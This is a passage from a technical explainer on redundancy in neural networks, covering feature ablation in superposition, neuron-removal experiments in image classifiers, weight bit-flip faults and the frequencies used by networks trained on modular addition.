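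This is collateral damage, which is different from concentration. A behaviour that relies on feature 3 would fail if we projected out w₃, but also if we projected out w₁ or w₅, because both are at 144° to w₃. Three of the five possible removals destroy the behaviour, although only one targets the feature it uses. If the behaviour were concentrated in one part that nothing else overlapped, only one removal would destroy it, and that removal would leave the other features intact. A narrow network may therefore be fragile because its features are crowded together, even if no feature is especially important.

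Subtracting only the feature's current contribution, x₁w₁, leaves the other features' contributions intact. If feature 3 is active alone, x₁ is zero and the subtraction changes nothing. Projection still changes h, because the reading w₁ · h is −0.81, all of it interference from feature 3. Projection removes this interference along with any signal from feature 1. If features 1 and 3 are both active with value 1, subtraction leaves exactly w₃, while projection leaves only the part of w₃ at right angles to w₁. The two methods give the same result when all the directions are at right angles, as in the earlier example with two neurons.

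In the toy model we know x₁, but in a trained network researchers have to estimate it, often with a sparse autoencoder. Bal found that this can fail even in the toy model. For one feature in each of five opposite pairs, the autoencoder's closest match lay along the right line but was never active when the feature was present. Subtracting the match's contribution therefore had exactly zero effect, although pushing the activations along the same line did change the model's output for the feature. Researchers can therefore overestimate a feature's importance if they use projection, or miss it entirely if they use subtraction.

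### What extra width protects

In a wide layer, projecting out one feature removes much less of each of the others. Random directions in 512 dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/512, so projecting out one removes about 0.2% of another's squared length on average. The loss per feature is small even when the wide layer is as crowded as the pentagon. Five features in two dimensions and 1,280 features in 512 dimensions both come to 2.5 features per dimension. If the directions are spread as evenly as possible, projecting out one removes a total of 1.5 units of squared length from the others in either layer. This loss is split among four features in the pentagon, an average of 0.375 each, and among 1,279 in the wide layer, about 0.001 each.

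As with the loss of neurons, the wide layer's advantage disappears if we remove the same fraction of dimensions from both layers. Projecting out one of the pentagon's two dimensions removes half of the features' squared length on average, and so does projecting out 256 of the wide layer's 512.

The average can also be misleading for related features. Shi and colleagues describe toy models in which features that tend to occur together have clustered directions. If a wide language model had similar directions for French and Spanish text, for example, projecting one out could badly damage the other while barely affecting most features.

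Width does not protect the deleted feature itself. When w₁ has length one, the feature's reading after projection is w₁ · h − w₁ · h = 0, whether the layer has two dimensions or 10,000. Writing the feature twice into the same vector doesn't help either. If the network adds the feature's value along both u and v, the total lies along u + v, and projecting out that direction deletes both copies. A researcher who found and removed only u might leave part of the feature behind and mistake the incomplete removal for redundancy. Information about the deleted feature may still survive in other features that tend to occur with it, or later layers may compute it again from another source, but extra dimensions alone guarantee neither.

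Width can still protect the same feature against the loss of neurons, as in the averaging argument. If the feature's direction has equal-sized entries on all 512 neurons of a layer, zeroing one neuron removes only 1/512 of the feature's contribution to its own reading. The layer would therefore look redundant when single neurons are ablated but fragile when the feature is ablated.

### Spreading a computation over many neurons

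The toy model only stores features, but real networks also compute new ones. Theories of computation in superposition address how a layer can compute more features than it has neurons, and their solutions spread each computation over several neurons.

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) studied a layer that has to detect, for every pair of yes-or-no inputs, whether both are on. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 inputs would need 499,500 neurons. Their construction instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the inputs. The neuron outputs the number of those inputs that are on, minus one, or zero if none are on. To check whether inputs A and B are both on, the next step averages the outputs of all the neurons connected to both.

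Suppose 20 neurons connect to both A and B. When only these two inputs are on, each neuron outputs 1, so the average is 1. If a third input, C, is also on and connects to one of the 20, that neuron outputs 2 and the average rises to 1.05. With only one neuron for the pair, the same interference would double the answer. Averaging is meant to dilute interference, but it also protects against damage, because silencing one of the 20 neurons lowers the answer by only 5%. Silencing that neuron also weakens the answers for every other pair among its connected inputs.

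Making this layer wider does not make it more redundant, however. With n neurons, the chance that a neuron connects to a given input is proportional to 1/√n, so the chance that it connects to both inputs in a pair is proportional to 1/n. The expected number of neurons connected to both inputs therefore stays the same as n grows. The extra neurons make accidental overlaps rarer, but each answer still depends on as many neurons as before.

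Hänni and colleagues also prove that the same answers can very probably be read from wide layers with random weights. In those layers, every neuron contributes to every answer with a weight inversely proportional to the number of neurons, so each neuron matters less as the layer widens. The two results have opposite implications for redundancy, and neither shows which arrangement training would produce. Both describe the limit of very large networks. Shi and colleagues point out that a logarithmic factor in the first bound reaches about 25 billion for a million inputs, so the bound is of little use for practical layer sizes. They also note that a network doesn't necessarily use an answer that a researcher can read from it.

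*Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) extended the approach from single logical operations to whole small networks, or circuits, packed into one large network. Its calculation of how errors spread through several layers was wrong, and *Circuits in Superposition 2* corrected it. The second paper assigns each circuit neuron to S neurons of the large network and reads its value by averaging them. Any two circuit neurons share at most one network neuron, so one active circuit can disturb another's reading by at most 1/S of the first circuit's signal.

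More redundancy then leaves room for fewer circuits. Since no two circuits share more than one network neuron, each pair of network neurons can belong to only one circuit. If each circuit has a single neuron, represented by S network neurons, then N network neurons can hold at most N(N − 1) / S(S − 1) circuits. With N = 100 and S = 5, the limit is 495. Doubling the layer to 200 neurons raises the limit to 1,990 circuits with the same redundancy, or the layer could keep 495 circuits and increase S from 5 to 9. A wide network could use its extra neurons either way, so we can't tell how redundant it is from its width alone.

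In these designs, each circuit uses only a small share of the layer, so removing random neurons mostly misses it, but removing its S neurons destroys it. *Compressed Computation* (2025) notes that published constructions generally rely on such sparse connections to limit interference. There is still little practical evidence for these designs. *Rotations in Superposition*, a test with hand-written weights, found that the corrected scheme worked when T(d/D)² was below 0.004, where T is the number of circuits, d their width in neurons and D the width of the large network. Superposition also requires Td to exceed D, so to meet both conditions the large network would have to be more than 250 times as wide as each circuit.

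Training can produce a similar pattern, although researchers dispute how much such small models reveal about computation in superposition. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who trained 50 neurons to apply ReLU to each of 100 features. When the loss was the squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the rest. When the loss was the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, the network handled all 100. It used 5 to 7 neurons for each feature, and each neuron supported 10 to 12 features. If the neurons contribute about equally, removing one would remove 14–20% of the signal from each feature it supports. Changing the loss therefore changed how many neurons supported each feature, even though the width stayed the same.

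## Do wider classifiers survive the loss of more neurons?

A wide network can use its extra neurons for spare copies of existing features or for new features. To find out which happens, researchers have trained the same image classifier at several widths and removed neurons from each version. They check whether the rest of the network, left unchanged, still gives the right answers, and whether a new final layer, or readout, can do so when trained on the remaining neurons. The new readout may use those neurons differently from the original one, so its success shows only that the information has survived.

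A network can fail after losing one neuron even when the remaining neurons still hold the information it needs. Suppose that a layer has four neurons with activations a, b, a + b and a − b, and the network obtains a by averaging the last two. If a = 1 and b = 3, the last two activations are 4 and −2, and their average is 1. Setting the third neuron to zero changes the network's answer to −1. A new readout could still get the right answer by taking a from the first neuron, and any two of the four neurons are enough to work out both a and b.

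### Removing random neurons at several widths

In *Frivolous Units* (2019), Casper, Boix and colleagues trained image classifiers at widths from a quarter to four times the standard size. Some were versions of AlexNet, a fairly shallow design, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Others were deeper designs, ResNet and Inception, some of them trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. All have convolutional layers, which apply small sets of weights, called filters, at every position in the image. The width of such a layer is its number of filters. Accuracy stayed the same or improved as the networks widened.

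The researchers silenced random units without retraining and counted the test images that kept their predicted label. They then estimated how many units each network could lose before 20% of the labels changed, and called these units prunable. If doubling the width doubles this number, the wide network can lose the same fraction of its units as the narrow one. Casper and colleagues show that untrained networks should follow this pattern. In trained networks, doubling the width more than doubled the number in every group except the ResNets trained on random labels. The wider networks therefore usually tolerated losing a larger fraction of their units, not just a larger number.

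The number of neurons the networks needed also grew, although it less than doubled. For example, a layer of 100 neurons might be able to lose 30, and a layer of 200 might lose 72. The removable share would rise from 30% to 36%, but the number of neurons needed would also rise, from 70 to 128. The extra width in these networks added both spare neurons and neurons that the networks used.

Casper and colleagues also counted redundant units, whose activations can be calculated as a weighted sum of the activations of others in the same layer. To do this, they measured how many directions explain 95% of the variation in a layer's activations. If 120 directions are enough for a layer of 200 neurons, the other 80 neurons count as redundant. The test doesn't remove any neurons, so it measures how much their information overlaps, not how the network behaves without them.

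A neuron can be redundant without being prunable. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, with outgoing weights of 5.5 and −4.5. Their combined contribution is 1 times that activation. Silencing the first neuron leaves −4.5 times the activation, so the network may fail even though the second neuron still has the same activation as the lost one. Conversely, a neuron with a unique activation and an outgoing weight of zero is prunable but not redundant.

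The difference also appeared in trained networks. Casper and colleagues compared two sets of AlexNets that differed only in the variance of their random starting weights. In one set, wider networks kept many more of their labels when random units were removed. In the other, robustness increased much less with width, but the correlations between neurons increased more. Both sets maintained their accuracy as they widened. The variance of the starting weights therefore affected whether extra width mainly made the networks more robust or mainly duplicated information across neurons.

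Weight decay, dropout and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) had only modest effects on the trends, and batch size and learning rate had no discernible effect. The number of redundant units also grew with width in networks that had memorised randomly labelled images, so the presence of redundant units does not show that a network has learned anything general.

The removal test was fairly gentle for convolutional layers. It treated each position in a filter's output as a separate unit, so a filter that lost some positions could keep working at others. The researchers also tried three random sets of units for each measurement and kept the most favourable result. Both choices make the absolute number of prunable units look high, but they applied at every width.

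### Why the number of surviving neurons can matter more than the fraction

Doimo and colleagues tested much larger removals, but only in the last hidden layer. They kept a random subset of its neurons, which they call a chunk, set the others to zero and left every weight unchanged. They repeated this 500 times for each chunk size. The table shows how many neurons were enough to keep accuracy on the training images close to 100%.

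| Task | Neurons in the last hidden layer | Neurons needed | Share that could be removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even handwritten digit | 512 | about 50 | about 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | about 100 | about 80% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) | 1,024 | about 200 | about 80% |

These results are compatible with the averaging argument, which predicts that removing 80% of a layer removes 80% of its output on average. A classifier outputs the class with the highest score, so it can lose most of its output without changing its prediction. If the scores for two classes are 10 and 6, removing 80% of the neurons might reduce them to about 2 and 1.2, which leaves the first class with the higher score.

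Removing neurons at random changes the answer only if it hurts one class much more than another. When k neurons remain, the typical size of this random difference between classes, relative to their scores, is roughly proportional to 1/√k. The reliability of the answer therefore depends mainly on how many neurons are left, not on how many there were originally. This means a wider classifier can survive losing a larger fraction of its neurons, provided that neurons in narrow and wide layers are equally informative and contribute about equally. For example, if a task needs 100 such neurons, a layer of 128 can lose 22%, a layer of 512 can lose 80%, and a layer of 4,096 can lose 98%.

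Accuracy on new images followed a similar pattern. Doimo and colleagues measured how far each chunk's test error exceeded that of an ensemble of 20 of the widest networks. Above a critical chunk size, this excess error was proportional to 1/√w, where w is the number of neurons in the chunk, so a chunk four times as large had half the excess error. Below the critical size, the error changed more steeply with the number of neurons.

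Complete networks trained at different widths followed the same law, with W, the width of the last layer, in place of w. A large enough chunk did about as well as a separate network trained at the chunk's width. On CIFAR-10, the network with 512 neurons in its last layer was 96.1% accurate, and the one with 128 was 95.2%. Removing three quarters of the wide layer should therefore reduce accuracy by only about one percentage point. On CIFAR-100, the network with 1,024 neurons was 81.9% accurate, and the one with 256 was 79.6%.

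So many neurons could be removed because the chunks carried nearly the same information. Doimo and colleagues used weighted sums of a chunk's activations to reconstruct the whole layer. For chunks above the critical size, the reconstruction was almost perfect, and the small remaining errors were almost uncorrelated. Two large chunks were therefore like two measurements of the same features with independent noise. The spare copy here is a group of perhaps 100 neurons, and no two neurons need to be alike.

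These groups formed late in training. On CIFAR-10, the full network reached zero training error after about 160 passes through the data. Chunks of 128 and 256 neurons reached it only during the next 20 or so passes. Stopping at pass 160 would therefore produce a network that fitted every training image but had less redundancy than one trained for those extra passes.

### When a wide layer has no complete spares

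Width alone did not produce these groups. When Doimo and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 network without weight decay, its chunks no longer followed the 1/√w law, and their reconstruction errors stayed correlated. Weight decay mattered more here than in Casper and colleagues' results, but the two tests have different standards, since a network can become better at surviving random damage without dividing into groups that each contain all the relevant information.

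On ImageNet too, a layer can be wide enough to degrade more gradually as it loses neurons, but too narrow to contain a complete spare. Doimo and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer classifier, with between 512 and 8,192 neurons in the last hidden layer. Test accuracy rose with width from 67.0% to 79.5%, but even the widest network misclassified about 8% of its training images. Its last layer did not contain independent copies, and a random half of the layer could not reproduce all the relevant variation in the rest. Yet in the *Frivolous Units* experiments on ImageNet, wider ResNets tolerated losing a larger fraction of their units.

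A layer of 512 neurons was wide enough for several copies on CIFAR-10, while one of 8,192 was too narrow for ImageNet, so whether a layer is wide or narrow depends on its task. The widths of the other layers can also matter. Doimo and colleagues fixed the last layer of a DenseNet, another image classifier, at 128 neurons and widened the layers before it. In the wide version, 16 random neurons from the last layer were enough to fit the training data. When they widened only the last layer of a narrow ResNet, test error barely changed. They report that widening the last layer alone does not make it redundant if the rest of the network is too narrow to fit the training data.

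By contrast, when Casper and colleagues widened one intermediate layer of an Inception network, they found more prunable and redundant units in that layer but not in the others. The result can depend on where neurons are added and how redundancy is defined.

### What a new readout can recover

In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues studied how much information remains in a random part of a layer. They took classifiers trained on ImageNet and trained new readouts to classify CIFAR photographs, flowers or breeds of pet from random subsets of the neurons in the second-to-last layer. The table gives the share of neurons they could discard while keeping 90% of the accuracy of a readout trained on the full layer. ViT models are transformers that process images.

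| Network | Neurons in the layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| ViT S-32 | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 2,048 | 95% | 80% | 50% | 95% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

On CIFAR-10, the networks needed roughly 100 to 200 neurons, although the layers ranged from 384 to 4,096. The wider layers could discard a larger share mainly because the number needed stayed similar. That number varied much more on the flower task, where ResNet-50 needed about 1,640 neurons and ResNet-18, with a layer a quarter as wide, needed only about 256. ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50-2 also gave different results even though the layers tested were equally wide. WideResNet-50-2 is wider in its earlier layers, so this could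 be the same effect as in the DenseNet experiment, but the two networks may also have been trained differently.

For a cleaner test of width, Nanda and colleagues compared versions of ResNet-50 trained with second-to-last layers ranging from 2,048 neurons down to 8. The redundancy gradually disappeared as the layer narrowed. With eight neurons, a new readout needed over 90% of the layer to come close to full performance, which in practice means all eight.

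These results concern the information in the layer and do not show that the original classifier would survive. This distinction helps explain why Nanda and colleagues found a lot of redundancy in an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 with 2,048 neurons, while Doimo and colleagues found no independent copies with 8,192 neurons. Nanda and colleagues trained a new readout, which could adjust its weights to the remaining neurons, and required only 90% of the full layer's accuracy, often on a task with far fewer classes. Doimo and colleagues kept the original readout's weights for all 1,000 classes and required almost perfect training accuracy for an independent copy.

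Random subsets may work well because the layer's activations vary mainly along a limited number of directions, and each neuron mixes several of them. Nanda and colleagues compared k random neurons with the k directions along which the layer's activations varied most. Once k exceeded about 20% of the layer, readouts trained on the random neurons and readouts trained on the directions performed about equally well. This resembles the example with a, b, a + b and a − b, where any two neurons are enough to recover both a and b.

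The researchers then tried to change the redundancy through training. They trained eight versions of ResNet-50 with dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.8 and another with DeCov, a penalty on correlations between neurons. They expected both methods to increase redundancy by making different parts of the layer useful on their own, but neither had much effect. If redundancy means correlated neurons, DeCov might be expected to reduce it instead. One reason it might not is that 2,048 neurons cannot all be uncorrelated if their activations vary along only a few hundred directions. To remove the correlations, the penalty would have to make the layer represent more kinds of variation. The researchers tested DeCov at only one strength, which they chose to make the penalty similar in size to the main training loss.

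Nanda and colleagues suggest that this kind of redundancy may be inevitable in a wide enough layer. That goes further than their evidence, since other training choices changed the amount of redundancy. It increased with training on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection of images, and with adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network. Adversarial training is meant to make a network robust to corrupted inputs, which is different from surviving the loss of neurons because a corrupted image leaves every part of the network intact.

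Average accuracy can also hide losses in particular classes. When Nanda and colleagues kept a random 5% of the neurons in the standard ResNet-50, the new readout's accuracy was 82% on trucks, down from 93% with the full layer, and 50% on cats, down from 80%.

### Particular neurons and weights

A network can survive most random removals and still depend on a few neurons, which are hard to identify from what activates them. In their 2018 study of single directions, Morcos and colleagues removed individual units and directions from classifiers. According to Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, that study found that a unit's preference for one class did not predict how much it contributed to the network's performance on new images. Chen and colleagues also describe work by Zhou and colleagues in which a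 few units largely determined accuracy on particular classes. Removing neurons from such a network could lower its average accuracy gradually but its accuracy on one class sharply.

In theory, dropout favours an even split between copies, which might prevent this kind of dependence. In the AlexNets, it had only a modest effect on how the number of prunable units grew with width, and it had almost no effect on what new readouts could recover from ResNet-50. These results don't rule out a benefit for the unchanged network, because dropout could raise the number of neurons a classifier can lose at every width without changing how that number grows, and the ResNet-50 experiment did not test the original readout.

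Chen and colleagues looked for essential individual weights. They call each weight a neuron, but setting a weight to zero removes only one connection, while removing a neuron in the usual sense removes all its connections. They ranked all the weights in several classifiers by absolute size, removed the largest 10% and retrained the rest. Accuracy remained 10–20% below its original level. Most of the lasting damage came from removing a narrow band around the largest 0.1%. When they removed the other bands of large weights, retraining restored almost all of the accuracy.

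Size was still a poor guide to importance for most weights. At most about 25% of the largest tenth of weights were also in the tenth whose individual removal changed accuracy most, compared with about 10% if the two rankings were unrelated. The experiments show that a trained classifier can have a small set of connections that retraining cannot replace. Removing 10% of the weights at random would leave about nine tenths of that set in place. Chen and colleagues did not test width, so their results don't show whether widening a network makes it less dependent on such a set.

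### More weights, more faults

All these experiments remove parts, but hardware faults can also change a part's value. In *From Arithmetic to Logic*, Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026) simulated memory errors by flipping each stored bit of a network's weights with the same small probability. They trained networks with one hidden layer of between 64 and 1,024 neurons on several tasks. On handwritten digits, at a flip probability of 10⁻⁵, the network with 1,024 neurons lost nearly 40% of its accuracy, while the one with 64 remained robust.

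The wide network also had to withstand about 16 times as many faults as the narrow one. With 784 input pixels and ten outputs, the narrow network has about 51,000 adjustable values and the wide one about 814,000. At 32 bits per value, a flip probability of 10⁻⁵ per bit produces about 16 flipped bits in the narrow network and 260 in the wide one.

A single flip can also do far more damage than losing a neuron. The 32-bit format stores a number's scale in eight of its bits. In a weight smaller than 1, flipping the highest of these multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸, or about 10³⁸. At the same flip probability, we should expect an average of about 0.5 such faults in the narrow network and about eight in the wide one. Some will be harmless, such as those affecting a pixel that is always blank. But one harmful fault can overwhelm every other contribution, much as a neuron stuck at a high value can,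 and the working spare neurons may be unable to compensate.

Bacellar and colleagues give a different explanation. They argue that flips change weights in a consistent direction on average, so the errors from n incoming connections add up and the squared error grows as n². Errors in random directions would partly cancel, and their squared sum would grow only as n. But if the correct signal grows in proportion to n, as they assume, its square also grows as n². The consistent error then stays the same size relative to the signal, so this argument alone does not explain why the wider network did worse. A test with the same number of flips in each network would help separate the effect of width from the effect of more flips.

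The type of fault matters. Floating-point networks in the same study collapsed at flip probabilities of around 10⁻⁵. Networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1 kept usable accuracy up to about 10⁻³, because a flip could change a weight's sign but not its magnitude.

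## How many features does a small network trained on arithmetic depend on?

The experiments on image classifiers counted neurons because nobody has a complete list of the features those classifiers use. Networks trained on modular addition are easier to study because researchers know their features. In this task, the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number p, usually a prime. With p = 59, for example, 40 + 30 gives 11. The network scores each of the p possible answers and chooses the highest-scoring one.

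### How the network adds

Each feature is a wave with a frequency k. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, set out the calculation for a small transformer. Writing w for 2πk/p, it has three steps:

1. The embedding, a table with one vector for each number, places the number a on a circle at the angle wa by storing cos(wa) and sin(wa). The frequency k is how many times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 go round the circle.
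2. The middle of the network adds the two angles, using cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching formula for the sine.
3. The output layer compares the result with each possible answer c, using cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).

The network doesn't need a separate step for the remainder, because adding p to a number turns its angle by exactly k full circles. The last expression reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The score of c is the sum of these waves over the frequencies the network uses:

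score(c) = Σ_k A_k × cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p)

Here A_k is the amplitude of frequency k. Frequencies k and p − k give the same wave, so there are (p − 1)/2 distinct frequencies, or 29 when p = 59.

### Why frequencies cooperate

Suppose p = 59 and the network uses only frequency 1, with an amplitude of 1. The right answer scores 1 and the answers on either side of it score cos(2π/59) ≈ 0.994, so the margin is only 0.006. Frequency 8 alone gives the same margin, but the highest-scoring wrong answers are 22 places away, because 8 × 22 is one less than a multiple of 59.

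With both frequencies, a wrong answer has to score well on both waves to come close to the right one. The answers next to the right one now score 1.65 out of 2, and the best wrong answers, seven places away, score 1.68, so the margin rises to 0.32. A second copy of frequency 1 would only have doubled the original margin, to 0.011. The table shows results for more frequencies, all with an amplitude of 1.

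| Frequencies used | Margin | Margin after removing the most important one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 0 |
| 1 and 8 | 0.32 | 0.006 |
| 1, 8 and 12 | 1.06 | 0.07 |
| All 29 | 29.5 | 27.5 |

Removing frequency 8 from the pair leaves every answer correctly ranked, so accuracy stays at 100% if the scores are exact. But if each score also contained random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the network would be right only about a quarter of the time using frequency 1 alone, while it would almost never make a mistake using both frequencies.

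Removing one frequency from the network that uses all 29 reduces its margin by only 7%, even though no two of its frequencies are copies. Like the ten-part network in the earlier threshold example, it still answers correctly because it has much more evidence than a correct answer requires.

A network doesn't need all the frequencies to get a reasonable margin. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, estimate how many are enough if they are chosen at random and have equal amplitudes. With m frequencies, the margin exceeds δm with probability at least ρ if

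m > [2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

For δ = 0.156 and ρ = 1/2, this simplifies to m > ln p. When p = 59, ln p is about 4.1, so five random frequencies have at least an even chance of giving a margin above 0.78. These numbers are rough because the derivation uses approximations. However, McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies in trained networks grew roughly as the logarithm of p.

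### Neurons that share a frequency

Several neurons usually carry the same frequency, and these can act as spares. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons and p = 23. Each neuron's incoming weights followed a single wave, cos(wa + φ), and its outgoing weights followed cos(wc + 2φ). The phase φ, which shifts the wave sideways, differed between neurons. If the activation function squares its input, as in the paper's theoretical analysis, one neuron contributes

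[cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ)]² × cos(wc + 2φ)
= cos²(w(a−b)/2) × [cos(w(a+b−c)) + 2cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a+b+c) + 4φ)]

Only the first term in the square brackets is largest at the right answer. The other two are errors, but they depend on φ, so neurons with different phases can cancel them. Three neurons with phases of 0°, 60° and 120° are enough to cancel the errors, and their useful terms add up to 3cos(w(a+b−c)).

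These three neurons are not spares for each other. Removing one reduces the useful signal from 3 to 2 and leaves error terms with amplitudes of 2 and 1. With ten neurons at each phase, removing one leaves the same error terms, but the useful signal falls only from 30 to 29. Neurons that share a frequency therefore become spares once there are more than enough of them to cancel the errors.

The 512 neurons in each network covered all 11 possible frequencies, with an average of about 47 neurons per frequency. The neurons for each frequency had nearly evenly spread phases and similar weights, so losing one should reduce that frequency's signal by only about 2%.

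Using several frequencies also helps this kind of network because the factor cos²(w(a−b)/2) makes each frequency's contribution depend on the difference between a and b. With p = 59 and a and b 29 apart, the factor is 0.0007 for frequency 1, which contributes almost nothing, and 0.96 for frequency 8. Removing a frequency can therefore damage some sums much more than others.

McCracken and colleagues counted the frequencies, and the neurons that carried each one, in networks trained from 500 random starting points per architecture. When they replaced p with 66, which is not prime, frequencies 22 and 33 had substantially fewer neurons than the others. These waves are simpler to represent because, on whole numbers, the wave at frequency 22 takes only three different values and the one at 33 only two.

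They also removed neurons from one frequency group at a time in a network trained with 91 in place of p. Two of the groups had only four neurons each, which mixed several related frequencies. Removing either group entirely had little effect on accuracy, so a network does not necessarily depend on every group it contains.

### Removing frequencies

*Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found that networks with a 128-dimensional embedding usually ended training with three to five frequencies. The researchers then removed all but one, two or three frequencies and tracked the test loss over 30,000 training steps. The network could not do the task with one frequency and still had a high loss with two, but with three the loss came close to zero.

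The network failed even though one frequency is enough in theory to rank the answers correctly. The training loss rewards a large margin, and a network with few frequencies needs very large amplitudes to get one. In the example with p = 59, a margin of 5 would require an amplitude of about 880 with frequency 1 alone, 16 with frequencies 1 and 8, and 5 with frequencies 1, 8 and 12. Weight decay, which these networks used, penalises the large weights that such amplitudes require.

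Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, removed frequencies from trained networks without retraining them. The networks had two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and p was 31, so there were 15 possible frequencies. They compared ordinary training with a version that equalised the strength of the learning signal across neurons. In each case, they removed either the frequencies that were strongest in the first layer's weights or a random selection. The table gives the accuracy after removal on sums left out of training.

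| Frequencies removed | Ordinary training, strongest | Ordinary training, random | Equalised training, strongest | Equalised training, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 94% | 91% | 94% |
| 4 | 44% | 83% | 73% | 87% |
| 6 | 19% | 62% | 46% | 71% |
| 8 | 6% | 44% | 23% | 50% |

The two networks were each over 97% accurate when intact. Both depended more on their strongest frequencies than on random ones, but neither collapsed when it lost two. Accuracy fell gradually as the networks lost more frequencies, although it fell much faster in the one with ordinary training.

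### Changing the training rule at a fixed width

Every hidden layer in this comparison had 256 neurons, so the difference between the two curves came from training. Sager and colleagues trained some networks the ordinary way, using backpropagation to calculate how each weight affects the error and Adam, a common method, to turn those calculations into weight updates. They trained others with deep feedback control, in which a controller pushes the network's output towards the right answer and each layer learns from the resulting change in its activity. They then kept only the strongest frequencies and counted how many each network needed to recover 95% of its full accuracy. Networks needed an average of 6.7 frequencies after ordinary training and 9.3 after deep feedback control.

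Deep feedback control differs from backpropagation in several ways, so this comparison does not identify the cause. The equalised version is a cleaner test because it keeps the direction of each neuron's learning signal but gives all the signals in the first hidden layer the same size. In ordinary training, weight decay shrinks neurons whose learning signals are weak, and about 84 of the 256 neurons ended up nearly unused, compared with none after equalised training.

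To summarise how evenly a layer used its neurons, the researchers calculated an effective number of neurons from the size a of each neuron's outgoing weights:

effective number = (Σa)² / Σa²

In the effective number of neurons, two neurons with equal outgoing weights count as 2, while two with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 count as 1.2. The effective number was about 154 after ordinary training and 254 after equalised training. The equalised network was also harder to damage. Repeatedly removing the neuron whose loss reduced accuracy most brought accuracy below 50% after about 23 removals in the ordinary network and 61 in the equalised one. Before any removals, the equalised network was slightly less accurate, at 97.6% compared with 99.8%.

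Dropout had a similar effect. Sager and colleagues removed between 0% and 80% of the neurons at random and found an average accuracy of about 67% after ordinary training, 77% after equalised training, and 79–82% with dropout. Dropout helped more clearly here than in the image classifiers, although those experiments were designed to answer different questions.

Weight decay can also change the number of frequencies at a fixed width. Ding and colleagues found that fewer frequencies survived as they increased weight decay. With no weight decay, all the frequencies survived but the network failed on new sums, so the extra features were not spares for a working behaviour.

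The number of features can also depend on how researchers define them. Furuta and colleagues' transformer used a few frequencies for modular addition but all of them about equally for modular multiplication. The multiplication network isn't necessarily more redundant, because it could also be using only a few features. Modulo a prime, every nonzero number is a power of one fixed number, so the network can multiply by adding exponents. A single wave in the exponents looks like an equal mixture of all the frequencies when researchers measure it in the original numbers.

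### Changing the width

Two of these studies varied width and counted frequencies, with opposite results. Ding and colleagues increased the embedding dimension from 16 to 128 and found that more frequencies survived. McCracken and colleagues increased the number of hidden neurons from 128 to about 8,200 and generally found fewer frequencies. They say they don't fully understand this result, which also depended on other training settings. The experiments widened different parts of the network, so they don't contradict each other, but they show that wider networks don't always use more features, even for this simple task.

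Other changes to the architecture can matter more. McCracken and colleagues report that networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding use every distinct frequency, and there are about half as many of these as there are numbers. This matches the 11 frequencies that He and colleagues found. Adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number of frequencies to a handful.

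Sager and colleagues varied the width of the hidden layers from 32 to 2,048 neurons but counted neurons in effective use rather than frequencies.

| Neurons in the layer | Effective number, ordinary training | Effective number, equalised training |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 30 | 31 |
| 128 | 101 | 127 |
| 512 | 205 | 509 |
| 2,048 | 332 | 2,046 |

After ordinary training, wider layers used more neurons but a smaller share of their total. The share fell from 94% at the narrowest width to 16% at the widest. But when the researchers added layer normalization, a standard step that rescales a layer's activations, to the first hidden layer, that layer used about 26 neurons whether it had 64, 256 or 1,024. This happened because layer normalization gave each neuron an adjustable multiplier, which weight decay could shrink towards zero.

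A network can have a high effective number of neurons without needing all of them. Sager and colleagues also removed neurons in the least damaging order they could find, stopping before accuracy fell below 95%. After ordinary training, the network with 256 neurons per layer needed about 70 neurons in its first hidden layer, and the one with 2,048 needed about 73. The wider layer could lose 96% of its neurons, compared with 73% for the narrower one. After equalised training, they needed 155 and 171. The training rule changed the number of neurons needed much more than an eightfold increase in width did.

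A wide layer might still fail quickly if it lost its most important neurons first, but Sager and colleagues tested this only on layers of 256 neurons. None of these studies compares the damage from removing a frequency at different widths. Ding and colleagues suggest that the extra frequencies in wider embeddings may make a network more robust, but they leave this for future work.

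## Do larger language models spread a task over more attention heads?

Researchers know which features a network uses for modular addition, but they don't have a complete list of the features a language model uses, so they often count attention heads instead. They choose a task, remove heads until the model fails at it, and compare the number removed across models of different sizes. If larger models have more spare heads, that number should rise with size.

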